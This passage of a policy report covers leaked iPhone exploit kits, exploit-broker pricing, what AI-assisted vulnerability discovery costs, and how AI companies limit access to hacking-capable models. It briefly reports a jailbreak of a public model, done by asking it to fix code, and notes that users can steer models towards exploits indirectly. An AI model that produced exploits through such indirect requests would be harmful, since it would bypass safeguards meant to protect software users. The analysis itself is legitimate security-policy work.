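In February 2025 Google captured part of the kit when a customer of a surveillance company, which Google did not name, used it in an attack. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. These sites attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere and searched them for cryptocurrency and bank details. Google learned the kit's name because the criminals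 once mistakenly used a test version that contained the developers' internal names.

The newest iPhone software that Coruna could attack dates from December 2023. In January 2024, Apple patched the flaw Coruna used to get into that version, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. So by 2025 the attacks mostly hit people who had not updated their phones, much as WannaCry had hit computers without the latest updates on a larger scale. Patching the 23 flaws doesn't remove all the danger, however. Google warned that several groups now have advanced techniques they can reuse with newly found flaws.

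Google could not tell how the kit had passed from one user to the next, but it thought the pattern pointed to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits that several attackers had adopted. *Coruna Exploit* (2026), by the phone security company iVerify, says that about half a dozen kits for taking over iPhones are on the secondary market at any time. It gives no source for that number and also advertises iVerify's product.

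### Where Coruna came from

Google didn't say which country had developed Coruna, but it observed that native English speakers seemed to have written the documentation in the code. iVerify thinks that a state almost certainly built the kit, that the state was "very likely" the United States, and that someone then leaked or stole it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, who told WIRED that the code resembles other modules publicly attributed to the American government. His argument depends on those attributions being right.

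Two former L3Harris employees made the most specific claim, telling TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. TechCrunch reported that both knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders can't check what they said.

The Russian security firm Kaspersky was more cautious at first. In 2023 it had discovered that someone had broken into the iPhones of dozens of its senior employees, and it named the campaign Operation Triangulation. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws. Lakshmanan (2026) quotes Kaspersky as saying that the evidence first made public was not enough to link the two sets of code. A shared flaw is weak evidence of a link, because anyone can write a new exploit for a flaw once its details are public.

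After analysing the code, Kaspersky (2026) took a firmer view. On 26 March, it announced that Coruna was an updated version of the framework used at least partly in Triangulation. It was confident that the same author had written the exploits that attack the core of the phone's operating system. Two of these date from after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, so the developer evidently kept working. Kaspersky's findings don't establish the developer's nationality or confirm what iVerify says about the United States.

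It is reasonable to suspect that Williams sold Coruna, but no public evidence proves it. He sold to a broker that supplied the Russian government and, if the former employees are right, the company he stole from built at least part of the kit. Suspected Russian spies used Coruna while he was still selling. However, ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) notes that it remains unclear which tools he took. The first user Google found was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian agency, and nobody has explained how that fits with a sale by Williams. Someone could also have captured the exploits during an attack, as Buckeye probably did with the NSA's. The link will remain a plausible guess until a court or an investigator identifies the eight components.

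### How long the escapes went unnoticed

| Case | Earliest known theft or reuse | Public discovery, or warning to the owner | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 | April 2016 | March 2017 | 10½ months | WikiLeaks published the files |
| Trenchant | April 2022 | October 2024 | 2½ years | A foreign broker had the code |
| Buckeye | March 2016 | 2019 | About 3 years | Symantec studied old attacks |
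| Jian | 2014 | February 2021 | More than 6 years | Check Point compared the code |

The NSA may have known about Buckeye and Jian earlier than the public did. In the two thefts by insiders, where the owner's account is public, the first sign of the loss came from outside. One reason is that copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Both insiders also had legitimate access and knew enough about the investigation or the logs to hide what they had done.

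The delay matters because an agency that doesn't know it has lost an exploit has no reason to warn the software's maker. The NSA's reported warning about EternalBlue let Microsoft release a patch before the leak. Buckeye, by contrast, could use the NSA's flaw for about a year before Microsoft patched it, and APT31 had at least two years with Jian. Even an agency that finds out may be unprepared. The CIA's task force criticised the Center for Cyber Intelligence for building tools without preparing ways to limit the damage if they got out.

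### Why the cases don't give a leak rate

To decide whether to keep a flaw, a government would like to know the chance that it will leak in a given year. In principle the calculation is simple:

yearly leak rate = exploits that leaked ÷ (exploits held × years held)

The share of government exploits that leak is unknown, because neither the number held nor the number leaked is public. Healey's rough estimate of the American stockpile leaves out exploits that contractors hold for other customers. The number of leaks is even harder to establish, because outsiders mostly hear about a leak when someone publishes the exploit, uses it carelessly or is prosecuted for the leak.

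Between 2014 and 2025, at least five known escapes affected American agencies or their contractors: Jian, Buckeye, the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7 and the Trenchant thefts. That is about one every two and a half years. The count excludes Coruna because its origin is unproved and it may be part of the Trenchant case. The true number would be ten if outsiders learn of half of all escapes, and fifty if they learn of a tenth. The public record doesn't show which is closer. The five may not be independent, since Buckeye, APT31 and the Shadow Brokers all had NSA tools from the same period.

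The rate also depends on whether one counts thefts or stolen exploits, because the thefts differed greatly in size. Williams took eight components, Buckeye apparently copied parts of a few tools, and Schulte took so much that the CIA couldn't measure it. Counting each theft once shows how often an organisation suffers a loss. If one counts exploits instead, the rate depends mostly on the largest thefts.

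Even a reliable average could mislead an agency deciding about one flaw. An exploit kept on a well-guarded server is mainly at risk of theft, but each use also gives the target a chance to copy it. So the exploits an agency values and uses most are probably also the most likely to escape.

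## How exploit brokers set prices

Buyers of exploits face the same risks of rediscovery and leaks as a government with a stockpile, and they have to account for those risks in what they pay. Their prices are some of the only public evidence of what a secret flaw is worth to the people who use it, and give a rough idea of what a thief could earn with an AI model that finds such flaws. However, the best-known prices come from advertisements, which are a poor guide to what buyers actually pay.

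### What a buyer gets

The buyer of a bare flaw still has to work out how to use it. A working exploit saves that work, and a full chain of exploits gets past all of a device's defences. Some customers want a maintained service, in which the seller also supplies the spying software and keeps the chain working after each software update. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that most confusion about this market comes from treating these products as one. In Ellis's view, a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain by turning it into lasting access, minus the costs of doing so.

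Brokers pay mainly for working exploits. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, announced that it would consider only fully functional exploits, SecurityWeek reported. Crowdfense offered between $10,000 and $9 million for a full exploit chain or a new, exclusive capability, and a proportional price for part of a chain.

### How a sale runs

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026), who runs a firm in this business called Margin Research, compares the customer's usual request to "bring me a rock". Customers seldom specify which exploit they want, and they can't inspect one before buying it. The seller builds an exploit, offers it for sale, and risks losing everything if someone else finds the flaw first.

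Buyers ask for a demonstration because an exploit they pay for first may not work, and a seller who explains the flaw before being paid has given the product away. In Zerodium's first public contest, in 2015, hackers had to show that they could take remote control of the latest iPhones.

Contracts also spread the payment over time. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of leaks, court records and press reports, contains the clearest examples, though it is best treated as a guide to those sources. In 2013 the Russian researcher Vitaliy Toropov sold an exploit for Adobe's Flash software to Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, for $45,000. Hacking Team agreed to pay half at first and the rest in two equal monthly instalments. In deals of this kind the buyer stops paying if the software's maker patches the flaw, so an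 early patch would have cost Toropov $22,500. Some sellers also receive payments for support, as Peter Williams did from Operation Zero.

Toropov's sale was non-exclusive, so he could sell the same exploit to others. An exclusive sale brings a higher price, but the buyer can't easily check that the seller doesn't resell the exploit. Brokers who only arrange a sale take a commission, and the compilation lists rates of 15% to 17%. In 2012, a broker known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000, and a 15% commission on that sale came to $37,500.

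The same flaw can fetch very different prices because buyers are few and secretive. In 2007, the researcher Charlie Miller published an account of selling a Linux flaw. According to the compilation, one American agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### Advertised prices since 2015

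Most brokers keep their prices secret, but Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, became known for publishing its own. It started that September with the iPhone contest, though Fortune (2015) was unsure whether the offer was genuine or a publicity stunt. In November it released a price list for many kinds of software, as Paganini (2015) reported in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the company tripled its standing iPhone offer the next year. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* reports another round of increases in January 2019. By that September, Zerodium was paying more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits (9to5Mac, 2019).

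In January 2025 Zerodium replaced its website with a page that showed only an encryption key. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to richer competitors and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of exploits.

The competitors advertised much larger sums. Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Williams's stolen tools, raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023 because of "high demand on the market", SecurityWeek reported. Bloomingbit lists its later offers, and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gives the Dubai firm's prices by target. In August 2025 a new company in the United Arab Emirates matched Operation Zero's $20 million maximum, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). The Treasury's February 2026 sanctions on Operation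 Zero also covered a broker named Advance Security Solutions, apparently the same firm, The Hacker News reports. The newest public offer comes from IRIS C2, a company in Virginia that Krebs on Security (2026) investigated.

| Date | Broker | Target | Advertised maximum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone (iOS 9) | $1 million | Fortune |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone (iOS 10) | $1.5 million | Reisinger |
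| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, no click needed | $2 million | Schneier on Security |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, no click needed | $2.5 million | 9to5Mac |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain | $20 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million | SC Media |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | $5 million | SC Media |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram chain | $4 million | Bloomingbit |
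| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone, by text message | $20 million | Red Hot Cyber |
| November 2025 | Operation Zero | iPhone (iOS 26) | $500,000 | Bloomingbit |
| July 2026 | IRIS C2 | Any major platform | $7 million | Krebs on Security |

The highest price offered for an iPhone exploit, excluding the two offers of $20 million, rose sevenfold between 2015 and 2024, or about 24% a year. Phones have become harder to break into, which probably explains much of the increase.

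### Why an advertised maximum is not a sale price

A broker's maximum price is for the best possible exploit, and the broker doesn't have to buy even that. Zerodium reserved the right to turn down any submission for any reason. Sergey Zelenyuk, the head of Operation Zero, said its $20 million offer might be temporary and that prices depended heavily on what was available, according to Cyber Security News.

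A broker can also advertise a high price without ever paying it. IRIS C2's website offers $10,000 to $7 million for exploits, but there is no evidence that it has ever paid anyone $7 million. Krebs on Security found that the site was run by Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, who have both pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud. Their company has registered as a federal contractor but doesn't appear to have any direct government contracts. Wohl said that researchers regularly brought the firm findings, though many were unfinished.

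The sales that have become public were much smaller. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero paid Williams $1.3 million for eight tools. The average of $162,500 each is less than 1% of its advertised maximum, though the comparison is a little unfair because few of the tools may have been phone exploits. Hacking Team's leaked emails show purchases from ordinary sellers. According to the compilation, the company paid $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit with an asking price of $150,000. Those sales are more than ten years old, and Hacking Team was probably not the richest buyer.

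Apple's bug bounties show a similar gap between the maximum and the average. Apple says it has awarded over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 per person. Its top award is now $2 million.

### What moves the price

An exploit's price depends most on its target. In 2024, Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Operation Zero has offered up to $200,000 for exploits against two brands of firewall and up to $150,000 for Microsoft Word exploits, according to Paganini.

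Buyers also pay more for an attack that works without any action by the victim. In January 2019 Zerodium offered $2 million for an iPhone exploit that needed no click and $1.5 million for one that needed a single click. By September it had cut the one-click price to $1 million and kept the no-click price the same. Bekrar said researchers had "flooded" the market with iPhone exploits, so supply evidently affects prices too.

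Reliable exploits stay scarce even when there is a glut of exploits for sale. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, then director of Crowdfense, told Vice that more iPhone exploit chains were on the market but that not all were "intelligence-grade". An exploit that crashes the phone one time in five may alert the target.

The premium for exclusivity is hardest to measure, because few sellers publish both an exclusive and a non-exclusive price. *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (Positive Technologies, 2026) records a criminal forum seller who advertised an iPhone exploit chain in April 2026 for $17,000 exclusively, or for $900 to $3,000 to each of several buyers. Crowdfense offers up to about 400 times that exclusive price for an iPhone exploit, so the seller was probably lying about the product.

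### How expected life affects value

A buyer who wants to use a flaw for as long as possible can estimate its worth with a simple formula:

value of a flaw = yearly value ÷ (discount rate + yearly chance of discovery)

The discount rate is how much less the buyer values a benefit for each year of waiting. The chance of discovery also makes later benefits worth less, because the access may have ended by then. "Discovery" means anything that ends the access, including a patch. The formula is exact if both rates stay constant and the buyer receives a full year's value at the end of each year that began with the flaw still secret.

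Suppose that access is worth $1 million a year and the discount rate is 10%.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1 million ÷ 0.16 | $6.25 million |
| 13% | $1 million ÷ 0.23 | $4.35 million |
| 50% | $1 million ÷ 0.60 | $1.67 million |

The 6% and 13% figures are close to RAND's two results, which predate the strongest AI models, and 50% matches Healey's guess about unused zero-days. A rise from 6% to 50% cuts the value by 73%, and even a rise from 6% to 13% cuts it by 30%.

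The loss is much smaller for a buyer who already has a target. If an operation needs only one month, the flaw has a 99.5% chance of lasting long enough at the 6% rate and a 94.4% chance at the 50% rate, so the buyer loses only about 5% of the value. The FBI made this kind of purchase in 2016, when it reportedly paid $900,000 for a tool for one iPhone. Faster discovery therefore hurts a government that stockpiles flaws for later far more than one that buys an exploit to use immediately.

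A lower value per flaw doesn't have to mean lower spending, because a buyer who wants constant access will need replacements more often.

### What a search costs with AI

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines the costs Anthropic has published. In one campaign with Mythos Preview, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole campaign is the fairer measure.

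Exploits cost more to produce. Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox, which cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 for each success. Anthropic cautioned that these exploits would work only without some of the browser's protections.

These costs are not directly comparable to a $7 million price for an iPhone chain. The full headline of Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A researcher at the firm used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find and exploit a flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. The model worked for just over 10 hours, which used about $25 of the researcher's monthly subscription. The exploit worked on a standard installation, so it was more finished than Anthropic's Firefox exploits. But the $25 leaves out the researcher's skill in choosing and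 directing the search, and the day spent working out what the model had done.

Checking vulnerability reports can cost as much as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from its work with Opus 4.6, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking that many reports would take $5,600 to $56,000 worth of an expert's time. They also point out that the cost of producing an exploit limits supply but doesn't set the price, which depends on the buyer's needs, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and whether a cheaper method would do. For example, a buyer who can phish a password won't pay $500,000 for an exploit, whatever it cost to make.

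A better comparison is a case in which a buyer paid for a finished chain. The security firm XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol to chain three Chrome flaws into an attack that took control of a Windows computer when its user opened a web page. Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, but it followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first Chrome chain had taken two months. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the winning chain, said that before language models the job would have taken four people six to nine months.

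That is 24 to 36 months of one person's work. Assuming each month costs an employer $20,000, the old cost was $480,000 to $720,000, well above Google's reward, and the new cost is well below it. So a chain that was once worth building only for a broker's customers can now earn a profit when reported to the software's maker. Another firm was slower than XBOW. It needed three months of part-time work with several AI models to build a five-flaw Chrome chain, and collected $117,000 in rewards, according to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*.

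Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the cost of finding one critical Chrome flaw with public models fell from $43 in July 2026 to about $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and its researchers already knew the flaw was there.

### The half-day argument

In August 2026 d'Antoine argued that buyers should treat half-days, the zero-days that AI models are likely to expose soon, as a separate kind of product. Zero-days in the most popular targets are most at risk, because AI companies, the targets' makers and rival hackers all search there.

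d'Antoine adds some risks that the formula above leaves out. A customer may refuse to buy because it believes its own model can produce all the exploits it needs. It may pay for an exploit that it already has, or that a rival also has. If the seller found the flaw with another company's AI model, that company may have a record of it, which could ruin the exploit before anyone uses it. She thinks that a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day for a brief period, so sellers and customers will have to move faster. The one-month calculation supports her on this point.

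One version of XBOW's exploit chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW had spares ready and replaced it, but a seller with only one exploit would have had nothing left to sell.

Her argument is still a forecast from someone inside the industry, and she gives no prices to support it.

### Whether prices have moved

If half-days were already common, brokers should be offering less for the most heavily searched products. The public price lists don't show this. An undated ForkLog article still gives Crowdfense's maximums as $7 million for an iPhone and $5 million for Android. Operation Zero's offer of $500,000 for iOS 26 isn't directly comparable with its earlier offer of $20 million, because the earlier one was for a full chain and the later one apparently covered single vulnerabilities. Real prices could also fall unnoticed for a long time, because a broker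 can keep its advertised price and turn down more submissions, as at least one did during the iPhone glut of 2019.

Bug bounties give better evidence because the buyers are public companies that actually pay. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in late 2025 and kept it there in August 2026, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). In June 2026 Apple restricted the low end of the market by capping the number of reports and adding a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple still accepts reports, although d'Antoine calls this a pause in the programme. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and has since changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the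 most useful kinds of report.

This fits a prediction by Pesoli and colleagues that unchecked reports will become almost worthless while well-documented flaws and reliable exploit chains stay expensive.

The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied exploit advertisements on criminal markets from January to October 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the advertisements and WordPress, mostly its plug-ins, for 15%. Some deals closed in under six hours, as d'Antoine would expect, but without figures from earlier years this doesn't show that the market has changed.

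### What a borrowed account could earn

These prices make it possible to estimate how much someone could earn from privileged access to a frontier cyber model. Suppose a skilled hacker borrows an approved user's account or bribes an employee to share one. The income from selling exploits would be:

income = weeks of access × exploits per week × share sold × price per sale

| Case | Weeks of access | Exploits per week | Share sold | Price per sale | Income |
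|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 25% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 50% | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| High | 12 | 2 | 50% | $500,000 | $6 million |

The rate of one exploit a week is based on XBOW's six days. The low price is about what Hacking Team paid for Flash exploits, the middle price is close to Operation Zero's average payment to Williams, and the high price is Operation Zero's maximum for iOS 26. The number of weeks of access and the share of exploits sold are guesses. The income in the low case is an average, because a thief with only one exploit would either sell it at the full price or earn nothing.

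The thief's gain could be smaller than these sums. If the thief had to pay for the AI, charges at XBOW's rate of $40,000 per chain would wipe out the low income and halve the middle one. Normally the account's owner pays, but a sudden large bill could expose the theft. The thief could also earn some of the money without privileged access, since XBOW and Searchlight Cyber both used a public model. If a public model would have produced half as many exploits, the stolen account adds only $160,000 in the middle case.

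The developer can also cut the thief's earnings after the sale. If it keeps a record of what each account asked and what the model found, it can report the flaws to the makers of the affected software once it notices the misuse. A customer paying in instalments would stop paying once the flaws were fixed. Under Toropov's terms, a thief whose exploits all stopped working in the first month would keep only half the price. The CIA had no such remedy after the Vault 7 theft, because it couldn't tell exactly what Schulte had taken.

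Even so, $160,000 for a month's access leaves enough for a tempting bribe. Williams risked a senior job for about that much per tool. An intelligence agency might offer more, because it would use the exploits itself and wouldn't need to make a profit on them.

Market prices are also a poor measure of the harm a stolen account could do. Buyers pay according to what they expect to gain, so the price leaves out the victims' losses. WannaCry's creators paid nothing for EternalBlue. A developer that protected its accounts only against a theft worth $320,000 would ignore most of the possible damage.

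## How AI companies grant privileged access, and to whom

AI companies don't let most people use their strongest hacking models without safeguards, so a stolen account with privileged access is worth more than an ordinary one. The policy behind this, *differential access*, is to shape who can use such models so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out the idea in detail in 2025, mainly for developers. Since then, however, the American government has taken a large part in deciding who gets access.

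### The idea of differential access

The institute objected that developers usually restricted a hacking ability because attackers might misuse it, without checking whether defenders could make good use of it. Withholding a model from everyone doesn't stop a determined enemy, who can use a slightly weaker open-weight model, steal a strong one or build one. Defenders would then have worse tools than their attackers.

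It proposed three approaches:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
| Manage access | Medium and higher risks | Vetted users, with limits on what each may do | Hard to run, and fewer defenders adopt the model |
| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as abilities that rival a state's | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | Most defenders get little benefit |

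The choice depends on what the model can do, what the developer wants to achieve and which defenders would use it. The institute rates defenders on maturity (how well they can use a powerful model and keep it secure) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). More powerful models should go to more mature defenders.

This rule works badly for a rural hospital or a small water company, which may provide critical services but have almost no security staff. For the most powerful models, the institute suggested that whoever controls the model could use it to test other organisations' defences as a service. The hospital would get a list of its weaknesses without using the model itself.

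### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic started near the strict end of this range. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join. Many of them maintain software that others rely on, and the new group also included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

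Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new partners, so outsiders can't check these choices. Glasswing had also reached only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. If the total is 200,000, the programme had reached one in a thousand.

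OpenAI began with a tiered programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, through which it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. In August it split the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Google announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners in July (Google DeepMind, 2026). It launched the larger Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026).

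Security teams could already apply to Anthropic for fewer safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, and since October they have been able to apply for Mythos too. All three companies therefore practise something close to what the institute calls "manage access", even for models they consider dangerous.

### Who can apply and who checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

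| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |

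Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued document and sometimes a live photograph. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. A company's red team (employees who attack its systems to test them) must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but it doesn't explain whether officials can veto an application.

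Anthropic relies on customers' word for some of its security conditions. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they carry out background checks, control their employees' devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces other rules. For example, if an organisation exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

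OpenAI says individuals must be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. They can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Organisations describe their security capabilities and planned work, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or testing teams.

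These checks mostly concern organisations rather than the employees who will use the models. They may keep out a criminal with a fake company, but they largely leave the customer to spot a dishonest employee. Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams both worked for organisations that would probably have passed them.

### What approved users may do

Approval removes some of a model's refusals, but not all of them. OpenAI decides this separately for each model:

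| Access | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No | No |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No | No |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Yes | With separate approval |

Users must also switch the reduced safeguards on, because they are off by default.

OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests under its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers get, complied with 95%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

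The difference in skill is much smaller. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. But Sol with Blue access did best in a harder browser test under the standard limit, and it also did better when OpenAI asked the models to find and report flaws. So Red customers seem to be getting mainly a model that refuses less. Despite Sol's low completion rate, XBOW and Searchlight Cyber both built serious exploits with it, probably because skilled users can direct a model towards an exploit without asking for one outright.

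All three companies limit the use of these models to authorised work. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI and Google prohibit customers from passing on or selling their access. Under Anthropic's terms, a security firm needs separate approval to use Claude in its work for clients. Its staff can use Claude to prepare a report for a client, but the client can't give the model instructions or see its raw output.

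In August Anthropic began using the same idea to reach many more defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, choose some of their own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with other security companies to put the model in their products. This resembles the institute's proposal for a testing service and is probably the most realistic way to help a hospital with no security team. But a list of flaws in unpatched software is useful to an attacker too, so the safety of these products still depends on customers scanning only their own code.

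### Records, and how access ends

Mythos users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. By default, they must also allow human review of requests that automatic checks flag. Google makes its partners track which employees use the model and how.

As an exception to Anthropic's rule, organisations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention can keep that arrangement for internal work. This protects their source code, and information about its flaws, from a theft at Anthropic. But if someone misused one of these accounts, Anthropic would have much less evidence of which flaws the person had found. Anthropic plans to solve this by running its automatic checks on records stored in the customer's own systems, but that service isn't generally available yet.

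Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove customers who serve outside customers without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October to set up a physical security key or lose access. Some had to verify their identity again after losing access to Blue, and OpenAI warned that reapplying might not restore their access.

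Ending a customer's access stops further searches, but the customer keeps every flaw the model has already found and every exploit it has written. None of the three companies explains in its published terms how it would recover them.

### What the public can use

By December 2026, the public could use models with safeguards that were more capable than the one Anthropic withheld in April. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks or limits risky security work, but anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts.

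OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI says it released the model broadly in September, and the public can now use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards. Google reserves its specialised cyber models for Fairwind partners, but any Google Cloud customer can use its repair tool, CodeMender, with public models.

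These companies restrict hacking ability mainly by making their public models refuse hacking requests, rather than by keeping their strongest models private. A user who gets past Fable's safeguards has much of the hacking ability available to a Mythos customer.

### Governments as customers

Governments began asking for access as soon as the strongest models appeared. In April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI also briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a June Financial Times report that NATO and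 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos.

In these programmes, the companies describe governments as defenders. Anthropic's tiers cover government red teams that test systems with permission, and Google gives priority to national cyber authorities. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks doesn't fit these terms, because the owners of those networks haven't authorised it. The companies could have separate agreements with such agencies, but their public terms don't describe any.

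The NSA wants more access than an ordinary customer gets. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency has a leading role in the government's programme for testing models, but the deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

### How the White House became a gatekeeper

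The White House objected to wider access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic expanded access in June after several weeks of work with the government. Officials then had few formal powers over such decisions, but within two weeks they had shown that they could switch a model off.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a US government order under export control law barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to be sure of complying, the company had to turn both models off for everyone.

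According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The method was mainly to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. This is Anthropic's side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the government shut down two models over something its own defenders could do with a rival product.

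Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government partly reversed itself and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI didn't name them.

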